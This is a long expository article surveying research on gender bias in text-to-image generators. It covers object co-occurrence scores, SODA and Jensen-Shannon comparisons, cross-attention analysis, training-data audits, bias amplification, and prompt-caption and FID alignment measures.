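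Like the ratio, the score ignores how often an object appears, so 12 ties with men and 1 with women would also give 0.92. To avoid reading much into rare objects, the researchers set a minimum count. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), the longer journal version of the study, sets this at 20 appearances with at least one gender for the larger caption collections but only 5 for the professions. An object that appeared five times with men and never with women would get the maximum score of 1, but if it were equally likely to appear with either gender, a 5–0 split in one direction or the other would still happen about 6% of the time.

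As might be expected, suits and bow ties scored close to 1, towards men, and bikini tops and leggings close to 0, towards women. Objects other than clothing were also skewed. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 and captions from the Flickr30k collection, "family" scored 0.11, "salad" 0.22, "meal" 0.25 and "child" 0.31, all towards women, while "golfer" scored 0.86, "skateboarder" 0.89 and "baseball team" 0.91. In another collection, among objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned, "apron" scored 0.33, or two aprons with women for every one with men.

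Some of these labels, such as "golfer" and "businessman", name people rather than objects, so their scores partly reflect how the detection software labels people. "Businessman", which leaned towards male prompts in several collections, also has a gender built into the word. "Cocktail dress" scored 0.95 or higher towards men, although plain "dress" leaned heavily towards women. The most likely explanation is that the software mislabelled some formal menswear.

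Chi-square tests on all the objects gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ for every collection and every version of the model. With samples this large, even a slight difference would be statistically significant, so the bias scores are more informative.

Wu and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the list of objects in each neutral image with the lists from its male and female counterparts. In all 15 combinations of model and caption collection, the neutral images were more similar to the male images than to the female ones. The gaps were small, between 0.01 and 0.04, so their consistency is better evidence than their size. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 and one collection, the similarity was 0.425 with the male images and 0.382 with the female ones. Neutral images were also closer to the male ones when the researchers repeated a single caption with 1,000 different noise patterns (0.773 for male,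 0.733 for female). Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in a small test of four items of dress, where Stable Diffusion's images of "a lawyer" differed from those of "a male lawyer" by 0.13 and from those of "a female lawyer" by 0.35.

The journal version concludes that objects named in the prompt don't differ significantly by gender, while objects the model adds by itself do. It therefore advises users to name the objects they want. This seems to conflict with the finding that models failed to draw ties and dresses on the "wrong" gender. The discrepancy arises partly because ordinary captions mostly mention things like tables, umbrellas and animals. But named objects did differ by gender for the COCO captions, which supplied about two thirds of all the images, and finding no difference in the smaller collections is weak evidence that none exists. Naming an object probably helps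 with umbrellas, but it is clearly not enough for clothes strongly linked to one gender.

To check the software, the researchers looked at 100 images for the 346 nouns in their prompts. Both people and the software found 227 of the nouns. The software reported only eight that people couldn't see, but more often missed ones they could, including "woman" ten times and "street" seven times. The check doesn't compare error rates for images of men and women, and the journal version acknowledges that a difference could bias the results.

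### The same object for men and for women

To count objects, researchers usually start with a man or a woman and record what else appears in the image. Two large studies from 2025 start with the object instead. Choi and colleagues name an object and the group it is for, then measure how the object's appearance changes with the group. Girrbach and colleagues name an object next to a person of unspecified gender, then count how often each gender appears.

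A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. It might draw the same silver laptop for everyone but show a man in 80% of the images for "a person and a laptop". Another model might split those images evenly but draw every laptop "for women" in pink. Neither test measures an object frequency disparity, because the prompt already asks for the object.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) present a method called SODA in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*. They chose eight everyday objects: cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. For each, they wrote a base prompt, such as "car, one product only, no people", and nine versions that named a group, such as "car for women". Two of the groups were men and women, and the rest covered age and ethnicity. Five models (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL) made 20 images per prompt,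 8,000 in all.

GPT-4o then described each image by eight features. It used four of them for every object, including the object's colour and the background colour. It chose the other four for each kind of object based on sample images, such as body type for cars. One of the researchers checked 1,040 of the descriptions and agreed with 92.3% of them.

To compare two sets of images, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of each value of a feature, say the shares of black, white and pink cars, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

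JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no value in common. SODA uses this measure for two scores, one comparing a group's images with the base images and one comparing groups with each other. A third score measures how uniform the images are and is 1 when all 20 have the same value.

On average, objects "for women" were further from the base images (0.295) than objects "for men" (0.266). Four of the models showed this pattern, and FLUX.2 Pro showed the reverse. Divergences can't be negative, so chance alone makes them positive, as with GEP. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.230 for women and 0.190 for men, but when tested by shuffling the group labels, its difference from the base images was significant at p < 0.01 for only three of the eight objects "for women" and none "for men". For GPT Image-1, all 16 differences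 were significant.

Men's and women's versions of objects differed most reliably in colour, with an average divergence of 0.730 across all objects. The body type of cars and the rim style of cups both reached the maximum of 1.000, but GPT-4o had picked each for only one image model. In three other image models, similar car features averaged 0.602.

FLUX.2 Pro made all 20 laptops for women rose gold and all 20 sofas for men charcoal grey, and Qwen-Image gave every cup for women a gold rim. GPT Image-1's toasters were all silver by default, but 90% of those for women were light pink. Choi and colleagues later ran the test on Google's newer Nano Banana 2, which also made every laptop for women rose gold.

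They count 852 cases in which all 20 images shared the same value and give this as 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group. That percentage is correct only if the total is 3,200, which is five models times eight objects times ten prompts times eight features. The total therefore seems to include the base prompts, which name no group, and some of the uniform features may have nothing to do with stereotypes. For example, GPT Image-1 drew every car as a saloon even with the base prompt.

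Poor prompt-following complicates these scores, as it did CogView2's. Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL produced the most varied images, but 22.2% of Imagen's and 56.4% of Stable Diffusion XL's broke the instruction to show one product and no people. An ambiguous prompt may have inflated the gender difference. Imagen and FLUX generated menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women", so Imagen's apparent shift from ceramic cups with handles to plastic cups without them was partly a shift to a different product.

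The wording "for women" can also lead the model to imitate products marketed to women, which are often pink. Choi and colleagues accept that real preferences differ but object to models exaggerating the differences. They didn't measure what people prefer, so their results show strong and sometimes total stereotyping but not how far it exceeds the market. In a follow-up on the most extreme cases, replacing "for" with "designed for" reduced the divergence between groups by 10.6%.

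### Which gender appears with a named object

Girrbach and colleagues used 3,217 neutral prompts. Of these, 500 named a physical object, in the pattern "a person and a [object]", and the rest named activities, places and occupations. Each prompt had five wordings, for example with "someone" or "a friend" in place of "a person". Five open models each made 40 images per wording, for a total of 3,217,000 images.

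A detector found the people in each image, and a vision-language model labelled each one as female, male or unclear. The researchers discarded images with no clearly gendered person and images showing both men and women, which left about 71% of the total. For each prompt they calculated

female ratio = images of women / (images of women + images of men)

They then grouped similar objects and averaged the ratios across the five models:

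| Object group | Share of images showing women |
|---|---|
| Underwear and swimwear | 83% |
| Jewellery | 77% |
| Furniture | 64% |
| Fruit | 63% |
| Audio equipment | 28% |
| Musical instruments | 27% |
| Vehicles | 26% |
| Metal objects | 21% |

Most objects had a much milder effect than these. The share of women for single objects clustered around 40%, and few objects produced only men or only women. Occupations were far more extreme, with about 96% women for nursing jobs and 1% for construction. Activities also varied widely, from 88% women for baby care and 76% for baking to 3% for mowing the lawn. Studying only occupations would therefore exaggerate how strongly a typical prompt affects gender.

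The typical object appears with women about 40% of the time, so the baseline for judging a particular object is 40%, not 50%. Musical instruments, at 27%, are 13 points below this baseline, and fruit is 23 points above it. The models drew women more often with flutes and violins than with drums and guitars, as human stereotypes would predict, but instruments as a whole still appeared mostly with men. Girrbach and colleagues had not expected this, though a general tendency to draw men more often would explain part of it.

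The filter kept about 94% of the occupation images, but only about 64% of the object images and 62% of the activity images. It probably removed so many object images because the prompt "a person and a [object]" often produces a picture with no clear person in it.

The researchers cut each person out of the image before the vision-language model labelled their gender, so that the background wouldn't influence the label. The model's labels matched human ones on 228 of 229 photographs. But the cut-out still includes whatever the person is wearing or holding, so if a necklace makes the model more likely to label someone a woman, the figure for jewellery would be too high. The figures for vehicles and furniture are less prone to this error, because most of a car or a sofa lies outside the cut-out.

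## Why objects change when only the gender word changes

In Stable Diffusion, a word in the prompt can affect the image only through the text encoder's vectors. If two images start from the same noise and their prompts differ by one word, every difference between the images comes from a difference in those vectors. The association between "woman" and handbags might already be in the text encoder, or the denoising network might have learned it from its training images.

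The gender word also affects the vectors of the words after it. The encoder calculates each word's vector from that word and the ones before it, so "umbrella" gets a slightly different vector in "a woman holding an umbrella" than in "a man holding an umbrella". Changing the gender word can therefore alter the umbrella or the background in the image, as well as the person.

### From the text to the finished image

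Wu and colleagues used their matched neutral, female and male prompts to find the stage at which gender differences first appear. They measured how similar the neutral version was to each gendered version in the text vectors, in the compressed grid at the end of denoising, and in the finished image. For the finished images they used six measures, ranging from pixel comparisons to the outputs of image-recognition networks. These are the average cosine similarities for prompts based on web captions, with the image row taken from a network called DINO:

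| Stage | Version 1.4, neutral and female | Version 1.4, neutral and male | Version 2.0, neutral and female | Version 2.0, neutral and male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| End of denoising | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Finished image | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.545 | 0.581 |

At every stage, the neutral version is closer to the male one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias begins in the text vectors and persists through to the image. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Text-to-Image Generation for Art and Society* (2025), extends the comparison to Stable Diffusion 3 and keeps that conclusion.

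The denoising network also seems to add a tilt towards men, so the text vectors are probably not the whole explanation. For the profession prompts in version 2.0, the neutral text was equally similar to the female and male texts (0.858 for both), yet the denoised grid was closer to the male one (0.779, against 0.766 for the female one). When the researchers repeated one caption with 1,000 noise patterns, the two text similarities differed by only 0.001, but the similarities after denoising differed by 0.040. Cosine similarity is a crude summary, and two vectors equally close to a third can still lead to very different images. However, *LightFair* (2025) also supports a role for the denoising network, finding that for occupations the text encoder introduces gender bias and the denoising network amplifies it.

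The pattern also has exceptions that Wu and colleagues leave out of their summary. When they compared finished images using CLIP, the neutral images were slightly closer to the female ones for two of the five prompt collections, in all three versions of the model. Those two collections supplied 87% of the images. On the other five measures, the neutral versions were almost always closer to the male ones.

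Whole-image similarity doesn't reveal much about objects. If the prompt "a person" usually produces a man, the image will resemble the one for "a man" simply because both show men. Explaining why the objects change requires connecting parts of the image to words in the prompt.

### Which words guide which objects

Cross-attention is the part of the denoising network that brings the prompt's words into the image. At each denoising step, the network calculates a vector for every position in the image grid (a query) and a vector for every word (a key). It then compares each query with each key:

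A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q contains the queries, K contains the keys, and d is the length of each vector. Softmax turns the results for each position into positive weights that add up to 1 across the words. Each position takes in information from the words in proportion to their weights. At positions where an umbrella is forming, the word "umbrella" usually has a high weight.

Adding up a word's weights over all the steps and layers gives a heat map of where in the image that word had most influence. Wu and colleagues made such maps with a method called DAAM, scaled them from 0 to 1, and kept the area above 0.35 for each word. They then checked how much of each detected object lay inside a word's area:

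coverage = (pixels of the object inside the word's area) / (all pixels of the object)

An object counted as guided by the prompt if its coverage by some word in the prompt exceeded 0.7. If a picnic basket takes up 1,000 pixels and 800 of them lie in the area for "picnic", its coverage is 0.8, so it counts as guided. The threshold for people was only 0.25, because the map for "woman" may cover just her face.

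Together with a check of whether the prompt names the object, this gives five groups. The examples come from the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime":

| Group | Named in the prompt? | Guided by a word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | Yes | Yes | Picnic |
| Implicitly guided | No | Yes | Basket |
| Explicitly independent | Yes | No | Park |
| Implicitly independent | No | No | Grass |
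| Hidden | Yes | Not detected in the image | Daytime |

The evidence for gender differences is strongest in the two implicit groups, which contain the objects the model adds by itself. Chi-square tests comparing male and female prompts gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ for both implicit groups in every prompt collection and every version of the model. For explicitly guided objects, the p-values were below 0.0001 in the COCO collection but ranged from 0.26 to 0.99 in the other collections.

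Clothing and belongings, including the strongly gendered suits and dresses, make up much of the implicitly guided group. The implicitly independent group consists mostly of backgrounds. In one collection, with version 2.0, stone buildings appeared only with men (a bias score of 1), and dirt fields appeared more often with women (0.17). Some background differences match no obvious stereotype. In COCO, for instance, basements appeared more often with men and passenger trains with women.

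The contrast between named and unnamed objects comes partly from the method. The male and female prompts name the same objects equally often, so the counts for those objects can differ only when the model fails to draw one or the software misses it. Unnamed objects have no such constraint. The tests also had less data for named objects. In version 2.0, explicitly independent objects appeared in about 10% of images or fewer, while implicitly guided ones appeared in at least 87%. Wu and colleagues report p-values for the groups but no overall measure of the gender gap's size, so their results don't show whether the gap is larger for clothing or for backgrounds.

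The word "independent" is misleading too. If the grass or buildings differ systematically between otherwise identical prompts, the gender word must have influenced them, even though no word's heat map covers them. Conversely, a dress may count as guided by "woman" because it is on her body, which doesn't prove that the word produced the dress.

One way the gender word could affect the background is through self-attention, in which each position in the image takes in information from other positions rather than from the prompt. Once a woman begins to form, self-attention can influence what forms around her. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) reports that self-attention layers mostly determine how a model fills in details that an ambiguous prompt leaves open, and that intervening in those layers reduces gender, age and race biases. Cross-attention maps therefore probably miss a large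 part of how a model chooses details the prompt doesn't specify.

In newer generators, too, a gender word affects the image at several points. *FairFlow* (2026) traced its effect in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 using patching, which copies a layer's internal values from a run with one prompt into a run with another. The two prompts named the same occupation but a different gender or race. If the copied values make the image look much more like the other prompt's image, that layer has a strong influence. In FLUX.1-dev, the influence peaked sharply at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, it was more spread out, with the highest scores at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. The scores measure change in the whole image and average the results for gender and race, so they don't show which layers add a handbag or a kitchen.

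### When "nurse" is close to "woman nurse"

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) proved in *Bias Begets Bias* that if the text encoder's vectors for "nurse" and "woman nurse" are close enough, the model must generate almost the same images for both prompts, and therefore mostly women for "nurse".

Their theorem compares images using total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to any set of images. TV is 0 if the prompts produce images with identical probabilities and 1 if they never produce the same image. The theorem makes two assumptions:

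- **Smoothness.** A small change in the prompt's vector causes only a small change in each denoising step. Formally, the output of the denoising function changes by at most L times the change in the vector, for some fixed number L.
- **Distinct groups.** "Woman nurse" and "man nurse" produce almost entirely different images, with a TV of at least 1 − ε. Here ε is a small number, less than half the minimum share of images that each gender should have.

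Let e(·) be a prompt's vector and T the length of the denoising process. If

‖e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

then

TV(nurse, woman nurse) ≤ ε

TV(nurse, man nurse) ≥ 1 − 2ε

To prove this, let D be the distance between the vectors for "nurse" and "woman nurse". Smoothness means that the denoising directions for the two prompts never differ by more than L × D. Over the whole process, this limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference, to T × L² × D². By Pinsker's inequality, the TV is then at most L × D × √T, which is no more than ε if the vectors are as close as the theorem requires. Since "woman nurse" and "man nurse" images barely overlap, "nurse" images can't be close to both.

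With ε = 0.05, the share of women in the "nurse" images could be at most five percentage points below their share in the "woman nurse" images. The same limit would apply to objects, so if 40% of the "woman nurse" images contained a clipboard, between 35% and 45% of the "nurse" images would too.

But Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness condition "extremely strong". If L and T were both 1 and ε were 0.05, for example, the two vectors would have to be within 0.05 of each other. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98, the typical value for neutral and gendered prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.0, are 0.2 apart. A larger L or T would make the condition stricter.

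The theorem also requires "nurse" to be very close to "woman nurse", not just closer to it than to "man nurse". Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that a model needs unbiased text vectors to produce balanced images. But their proof establishes this only for extreme bias, so it doesn't rule out balanced images from a model whose vectors are moderately biased towards one gender.

To test whether moderate bias matters in practice, they compared text vectors with images for 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found a mild correlation. This correlation could come from the training images rather than the vectors, so they also trained a small model from scratch on balanced data. They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training images, with 6,000 each of male nurses, female nurses, male philosophers, female philosophers, and men and women with no stated occupation. The text vectors came from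 an older set with known gender bias. In that set, "nurse" is closer to "woman" (cosine similarity 0.441) than to "man" (0.255), "philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" is about equally close to both.

| Prompt | Women in the training images | Women in the generated images | Images that reviewers could label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 50% | 59.6% | 109 |
| Person | 50% | 50.4% | 139 |
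| Philosopher | 50% | 44.6% | 130 |

All three results fit the prediction that biased vectors can skew the images even when the training data is balanced. But with so few images, a split as uneven as the one for nurses would occur about 5% of the time by chance, and the one for philosophers about 25% of the time. The gap between nurses and philosophers is stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02.

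The model's images were only 64 pixels wide, and the reviewers discarded 61 of the 170 nurse images because of poor quality, unclear gender or the wrong occupation. If they found male nurses harder to recognise than female ones, the filtering could have raised the share of women. The experiment makes it plausible that text vectors alone can cause some bias. But for many occupations the skews are far smaller than those of commercial models, so much of the bias in those models could come from their training images.

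### What the training images contribute

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, the largest audit of such images, used software to find and label almost 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images with people showed both men and women.

The researchers then tested whether these images could predict a model's bias. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it and calculated the share of their pictures that showed women, leaving out pictures with both genders. They then generated images of the same kinds of people with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and calculated the share of women again.

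In a linear fit of the two sets of shares, the training pictures accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation between words in how often the model drew women (R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4). For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the photographs used to test it.

Balancing the data wouldn't necessarily remove two thirds of the bias, because R² measures how well the training shares predict differences between words and ignores any shift that applies to all of them. If a model's share of women were ten percentage points below the training share for every word, the fit would still be perfect. On the other hand, the audit may understate how closely the two Stable Diffusion models follow their own data, because they learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B.

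Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect associations. A word that seldom appears with women could still become linked to them through other words in the same captions. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points, so the straight-line fit isn't the main source of the unexplained variation.

The prediction test covers who appears in an image, not which objects appear with them, but the audit also looked for themes in machine-written descriptions of the people. Sports were more common among the themes associated with men. The themes most associated with white women included flowers and beauty pageants, and those most associated with white men included ice hockey and motor racing. If the descriptions are accurate, the training pictures already link gender to surroundings, which could produce gender-to-context bias. A direct test would compare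 how often an object appears with women in the training pictures and in the generated ones.

### When prompts and captions don't match

Models often seem to exaggerate the imbalances in their training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of this apparent amplification comes from comparing prompts with captions that are worded differently. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". With G for the percentage of women in the generated images and T for the percentage in the training images,

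amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, their share goes from 25 to 40 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

But the training captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts don't. Caption writers are also more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women specified the gender, compared with 30% of those for men. A prompt that just says "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that leave gender out, and those captions come mostly with pictures of men. When Seshadri and colleagues restricted the comparison to captions more like the prompts, the average amplification fell by almost two thirds:

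| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points, partly because many captions state the gender and the model's images matched it about 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of how much bias the model adds when prompts are worded like the training captions.

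These averages leave out occupations where the skew switched direction between the training and generated images. Amplification also varied widely by prompt. Even with the closest-matching captions, it was 1.11 points for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for those that began "A portrait photo of". "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the text encoder, because the data OpenAI used to train CLIP isn't public.

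The same mismatch could affect objects. If people write "woman" in a caption mainly when the person's gender is unexpected or is the point of the picture, a model learns to associate the word with the clothes and rooms in an unusual selection of photographs. A prompt for "a woman cooking" may then produce surroundings typical of that selection rather than of all the training pictures that show women cooking. Seshadri and colleagues compared only the shares of men and women, so testing this would require counting objects in both sets of photographs.

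## Whether images of women and men match their prompts equally well

Generated images of women and men can show different surroundings and still match their prompts. If the prompt "a woman holding an umbrella" produces a woman with an umbrella and a handbag, the handbag adds to an object frequency disparity, but the image still matches the prompt. To find out whether images match their prompts less well for one gender, researchers have to score each image against its prompt and compare the average scores for women and men.

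The prompt-caption test measures how well an image matches its prompt by having a second model describe the image and checking how much of the prompt appears in the description. The test is therefore a small downstream task itself.

### The prompt-caption test, step by step

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender word.
2. Generate many images from each prompt.
3. Give each image, without its prompt, to a captioning model.
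4. Score how closely the caption matches the prompt.
5. Average the scores for women and for men, and subtract one average from the other.

Step 4 usually relies on word overlap or on embedding similarity. CIDEr, a common overlap score, comes from research on captioning photographs. It takes every phrase of one to four words in a sentence and gives it a weight:

weight(phrase) = (times it appears in the sentence) × log(N / N(phrase))

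N is the number of pictures in a reference collection, and N(phrase) is the number of those pictures whose captions contain the phrase. A rare word like "umbrella" therefore counts for more than "a". If gₙ is the list of weights for phrases of n words, then

CIDEr(caption, prompt) = ¼ × [cos(g₁) + cos(g₂) + cos(g₃) + cos(g₄)]

where each cosine compares the caption's list with the prompt's. Some programs multiply the result by 10.

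A simplified version shows how the score behaves. Count only single words, skip small ones like "a" and "in", and give the rest equal weight. If no word repeats, the cosine becomes

score = shared words / √(words in the prompt × words in the caption)

The prompt "a woman holding an umbrella in the rain" has four words that count: woman, holding, umbrella and rain.

| What the image shows | Caption | Score |
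|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the prompt asked for | a woman holding an umbrella in the rain | 1.00 |
| The same, plus a handbag | a woman holding an umbrella and a handbag in the rain | 0.89 |
| No rain | a woman holding an umbrella | 0.87 |
| A man | a man holding an umbrella in the rain | 0.75 |
| Exactly what the prompt asked for | a woman walks through a downpour under an umbrella | 0.50 |

The added handbag lowers the score almost as much as the missing rain, although only the missing rain is an error. If half the images of women contain a handbag that the captioner mentions, and the images of men contain nothing extra, the average would be 0.95 for women and 1.00 for men, even though every image matches its prompt. A difference in object frequencies can therefore produce a gap in prompt-caption alignment by itself. If the model added ties to the men instead, men would have the lower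 average.

The last row has the lowest score in the table, below even the image of the wrong gender, because the captioner described a correct image in different words from the prompt. Researchers who score captions of photographs often have several human descriptions of each picture to compare with, which reduces this problem, but here the prompt is the only one. Differences in wording cancel out of the comparison between genders if they are equally common for both, but not if, say, the captioner varies between "woman", "lady" and "girl" but nearly always writes "man". The captioner's factual mistakes can also create a gap between genders.

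Embedding similarity, the cosine between the caption's vector and the prompt's, handles differences in wording better because "downpour" and "rain" have similar vectors. But "man" and "woman" also tend to have similar vectors, so a wrong gender may barely lower the score. Researchers who use embeddings should report the rate of wrong-gender images separately.

### From a test of alignment to a test of bias

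Researchers used captioning to test image generators before anyone used it to study bias. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2023), in *DALL-EVAL*, list it among the established tests of alignment, with CIDEr as the usual score. They object that "there are 2 apples" and "two apples" describe the same picture but get different scores, and that a caption score does not show what went wrong in the image. They preferred to check whether an object detector found the right objects, in the right number and position. They also generated images of men and women in 83 professions, but used them to study gender, skin tone and clothing rather than alignment.

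In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) used image captions in a set of three bias measures. They generated images from 369 neutral prompts, such as "a person wearing a watch", and captioned them with the BLIP model. A filter then removed filler words and repeats from the prompts and captions and matched synonyms.

**Distribution bias** measures how evenly words are spread across all the captions. The researchers count each word, sort the counts, rescale them so that the commonest word gets 1 and the rarest 0, and add up the area under the resulting curve:

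B = Σ (nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁) / 2

Here nᵢ is the rescaled count of word i. A larger area means a more even spread of counts and less bias. If "man" far outnumbers the other words, their counts shrink towards 0 and so does the area.

**Jaccard hallucination** compares the set of words in a prompt, X, with the set in its caption, Y:

H = average of (1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|)

It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they share nothing. In the umbrella example, the image with a handbag would get 1 − 4/5 = 0.20, and the one without rain would get 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Added and missing objects both raise the value, so the value alone doesn't show which occurred.

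**Miss rate** is the share of images that CLIP, used as a yes-or-no classifier, judges not to match the prompt.

These are the results for the four unmodified models:

| Model | Distribution bias (larger is more even) | Jaccard hallucination | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.12 | 0.656 | 1.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 5.69 | 0.650 | 0.9% |
| Kandinsky | 4.51 | 0.639 | 0.4% |
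| DeepFloyd-IF | 6.67 | 0.652 | 0.4% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile if both measure failures to follow the prompt. By the hallucination measure, prompts and captions share only about a third of their combined words, yet at least 98% of the images pass the CLIP check. Most of the hallucination value probably comes from ordinary differences between a short prompt and a description of a full picture. Vice and colleagues also ran the measure on real photographs with their existing captions, and the values were even higher, 0.745 for COCO and 0.860 for Flickr30k. A value of 0.65 is therefore not a sign of a bad model, and the measure is useful mainly for comparing similar sets of images.

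To check that the measures respond to bias, the researchers corrupted the models to insert McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola products. With COCO captions about burgers, coffee and drinks, the heaviest corruption raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's hallucination score from 0.726 to 0.912 and its miss rate from 1.1% to 24.2%. Distribution bias was a less dependable measure. With the 369 general prompts, the heaviest corruption raised the area for DeepFloyd-IF from 6.67 to 14.93, so the model looked less biased, probably because "man" no longer dominated the captions.

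None of these results compares alignment for women and men, because the prompts were neutral. The captions do show who appeared in the images. Kandinsky's contained "man" 2,033 times and "woman" 536 times. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applied the same three measures much more widely, but its prompts named random objects.

No study appears to have run the full prompt-caption test separately for women and men on current image models, although splitting Jaccard hallucination by gender would require only paired prompts and a separate average for each gender.

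### Does the image show the requested gender?

Other kinds of comparison exist, but there are few of them. Wan and colleagues reviewed 36 papers and list only two under gender differences in image quality, a category that includes alignment. The very large audit by Girrbach and colleagues used neutral prompts, so it can't measure how well models follow a gender word. The available comparisons do not show a consistent gap against women or men.

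The most basic failure is drawing the wrong gender. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured it with prompts such as "a photo of a man who works as a dentist", covering 83 professions. A vision-language model, BLIP-2, labelled the person in each image as male or female. The mismatch rate is the share of images whose label differs from the prompt. With M for the rate on male prompts, F for the rate on female prompts and O for the overall rate, they also calculated

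composite = √(O² + (F − M)²)

The composite is low only if errors are rare and equally common for both genders. The unmodified models scored as follows:

| Model | Overall mismatch rate | Gap between male and female prompts | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.35% | 3.87 points | 4.42 |
| CoDi | 5.54% | 3.94 points | 6.85 |

The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which gender did worse. If the same gender did worse in every run, the rates for the two genders would be about 4.3% and 0.4% for Stable Diffusion XL, and 7.5% and 3.6% for CoDi.

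Chance also inflates these gaps. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the spread between runs suggests that each run used one image per prompt, or 83 images of each gender. With so few images, a model that treated both genders equally would still show an average gap of about 1.8 points at Stable Diffusion XL's error rate and 2.8 points at CoDi's. Stable Diffusion XL's gap is therefore probably real, but much of CoDi's could be noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, a researcher needs about 1,100 images of each gender, and more if the errors cluster in a few professions.

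Stable Diffusion XL and CoDi both followed gender words in prompts far better than they balanced women and men when prompts were neutral. Zhao and colleagues examined ten images per profession from neutral prompts and found that the more common gender made up an average of 83% of a profession's images with Stable Diffusion XL and 85% with CoDi. A model that picked the gender in each image at random would average about 62%. *INFELM* (2025) similarly found that unequal representation was generally a bigger problem than alignment errors in nine industrial models. It also found that errors in skin tone were significantly more common than errors in gender.

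Low averages can hide bad results for particular prompts. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, generated 250 images for each gendered occupation prompt and labelled them with a face classifier. These are some of the worst cases they report for the first version of Stable Diffusion:

| Prompt | Images showing the other gender |
|---|---|
| Male administrative assistant | 60% |
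| Male receptionist | 53% |
| Male housekeeper | 25% |
| Female police officer | 24% |
| Female roofer | 19% |
| Male paralegal | 18% |
| Female cook | 10% |

For most of these prompts, the model reverted to the stereotype for the job, and the largest failures were on prompts for men. This is a functional harm because someone who wants a male receptionist would need about two attempts on average to get one, and someone who wants a female police officer would need about 1.3. DALL-E 2 did better, with error rates of around 5% for prompts such as "male childcare worker" and "female security guard". These prompts are selected examples, so they can't show whether men or women fare worse overall. Newer models can have the same problem, as Qwen-Image also generated men when prompted for "woman movers".

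### Resemblance to real photographs

Naik and Nushi also compared image quality by gender. For each prompt, such as "female doctor", they collected real pictures from an image search for the same phrase. They then calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from an image-recognition network:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Each μ is the average of the features in one set, each Σ describes how those features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the generated images resemble the real ones more closely.

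With a few exceptions, the model's images of an occupation had a better FID for the gender it generated more often. DALL-E 2's images of male chief executives, crane operators, roofers and bus drivers were closer to real pictures than its images of female ones. For nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers and administrative assistants, the images of women were closer. Again, which gender is at a disadvantage depends on the stereotype of the job.

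FID is a poor substitute for prompt-image alignment, though. For "announcer", DALL-E 2 scored 164 with "male" in the prompt, 201 with no gender and 237 with "female". Naik and Nushi think much of the difference may arise because the images of female announcers showed mostly East Asian women and varied little, but each image could still match its prompt perfectly. The reference pictures also differed by gender, so unusual search results for "female roofer" would affect the score as much as unusual generated images. Small samples also inflate FID, and 250 images is a small sample for this measure. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) used 30,000 prompts to calculate it.

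### Ratings of the whole image

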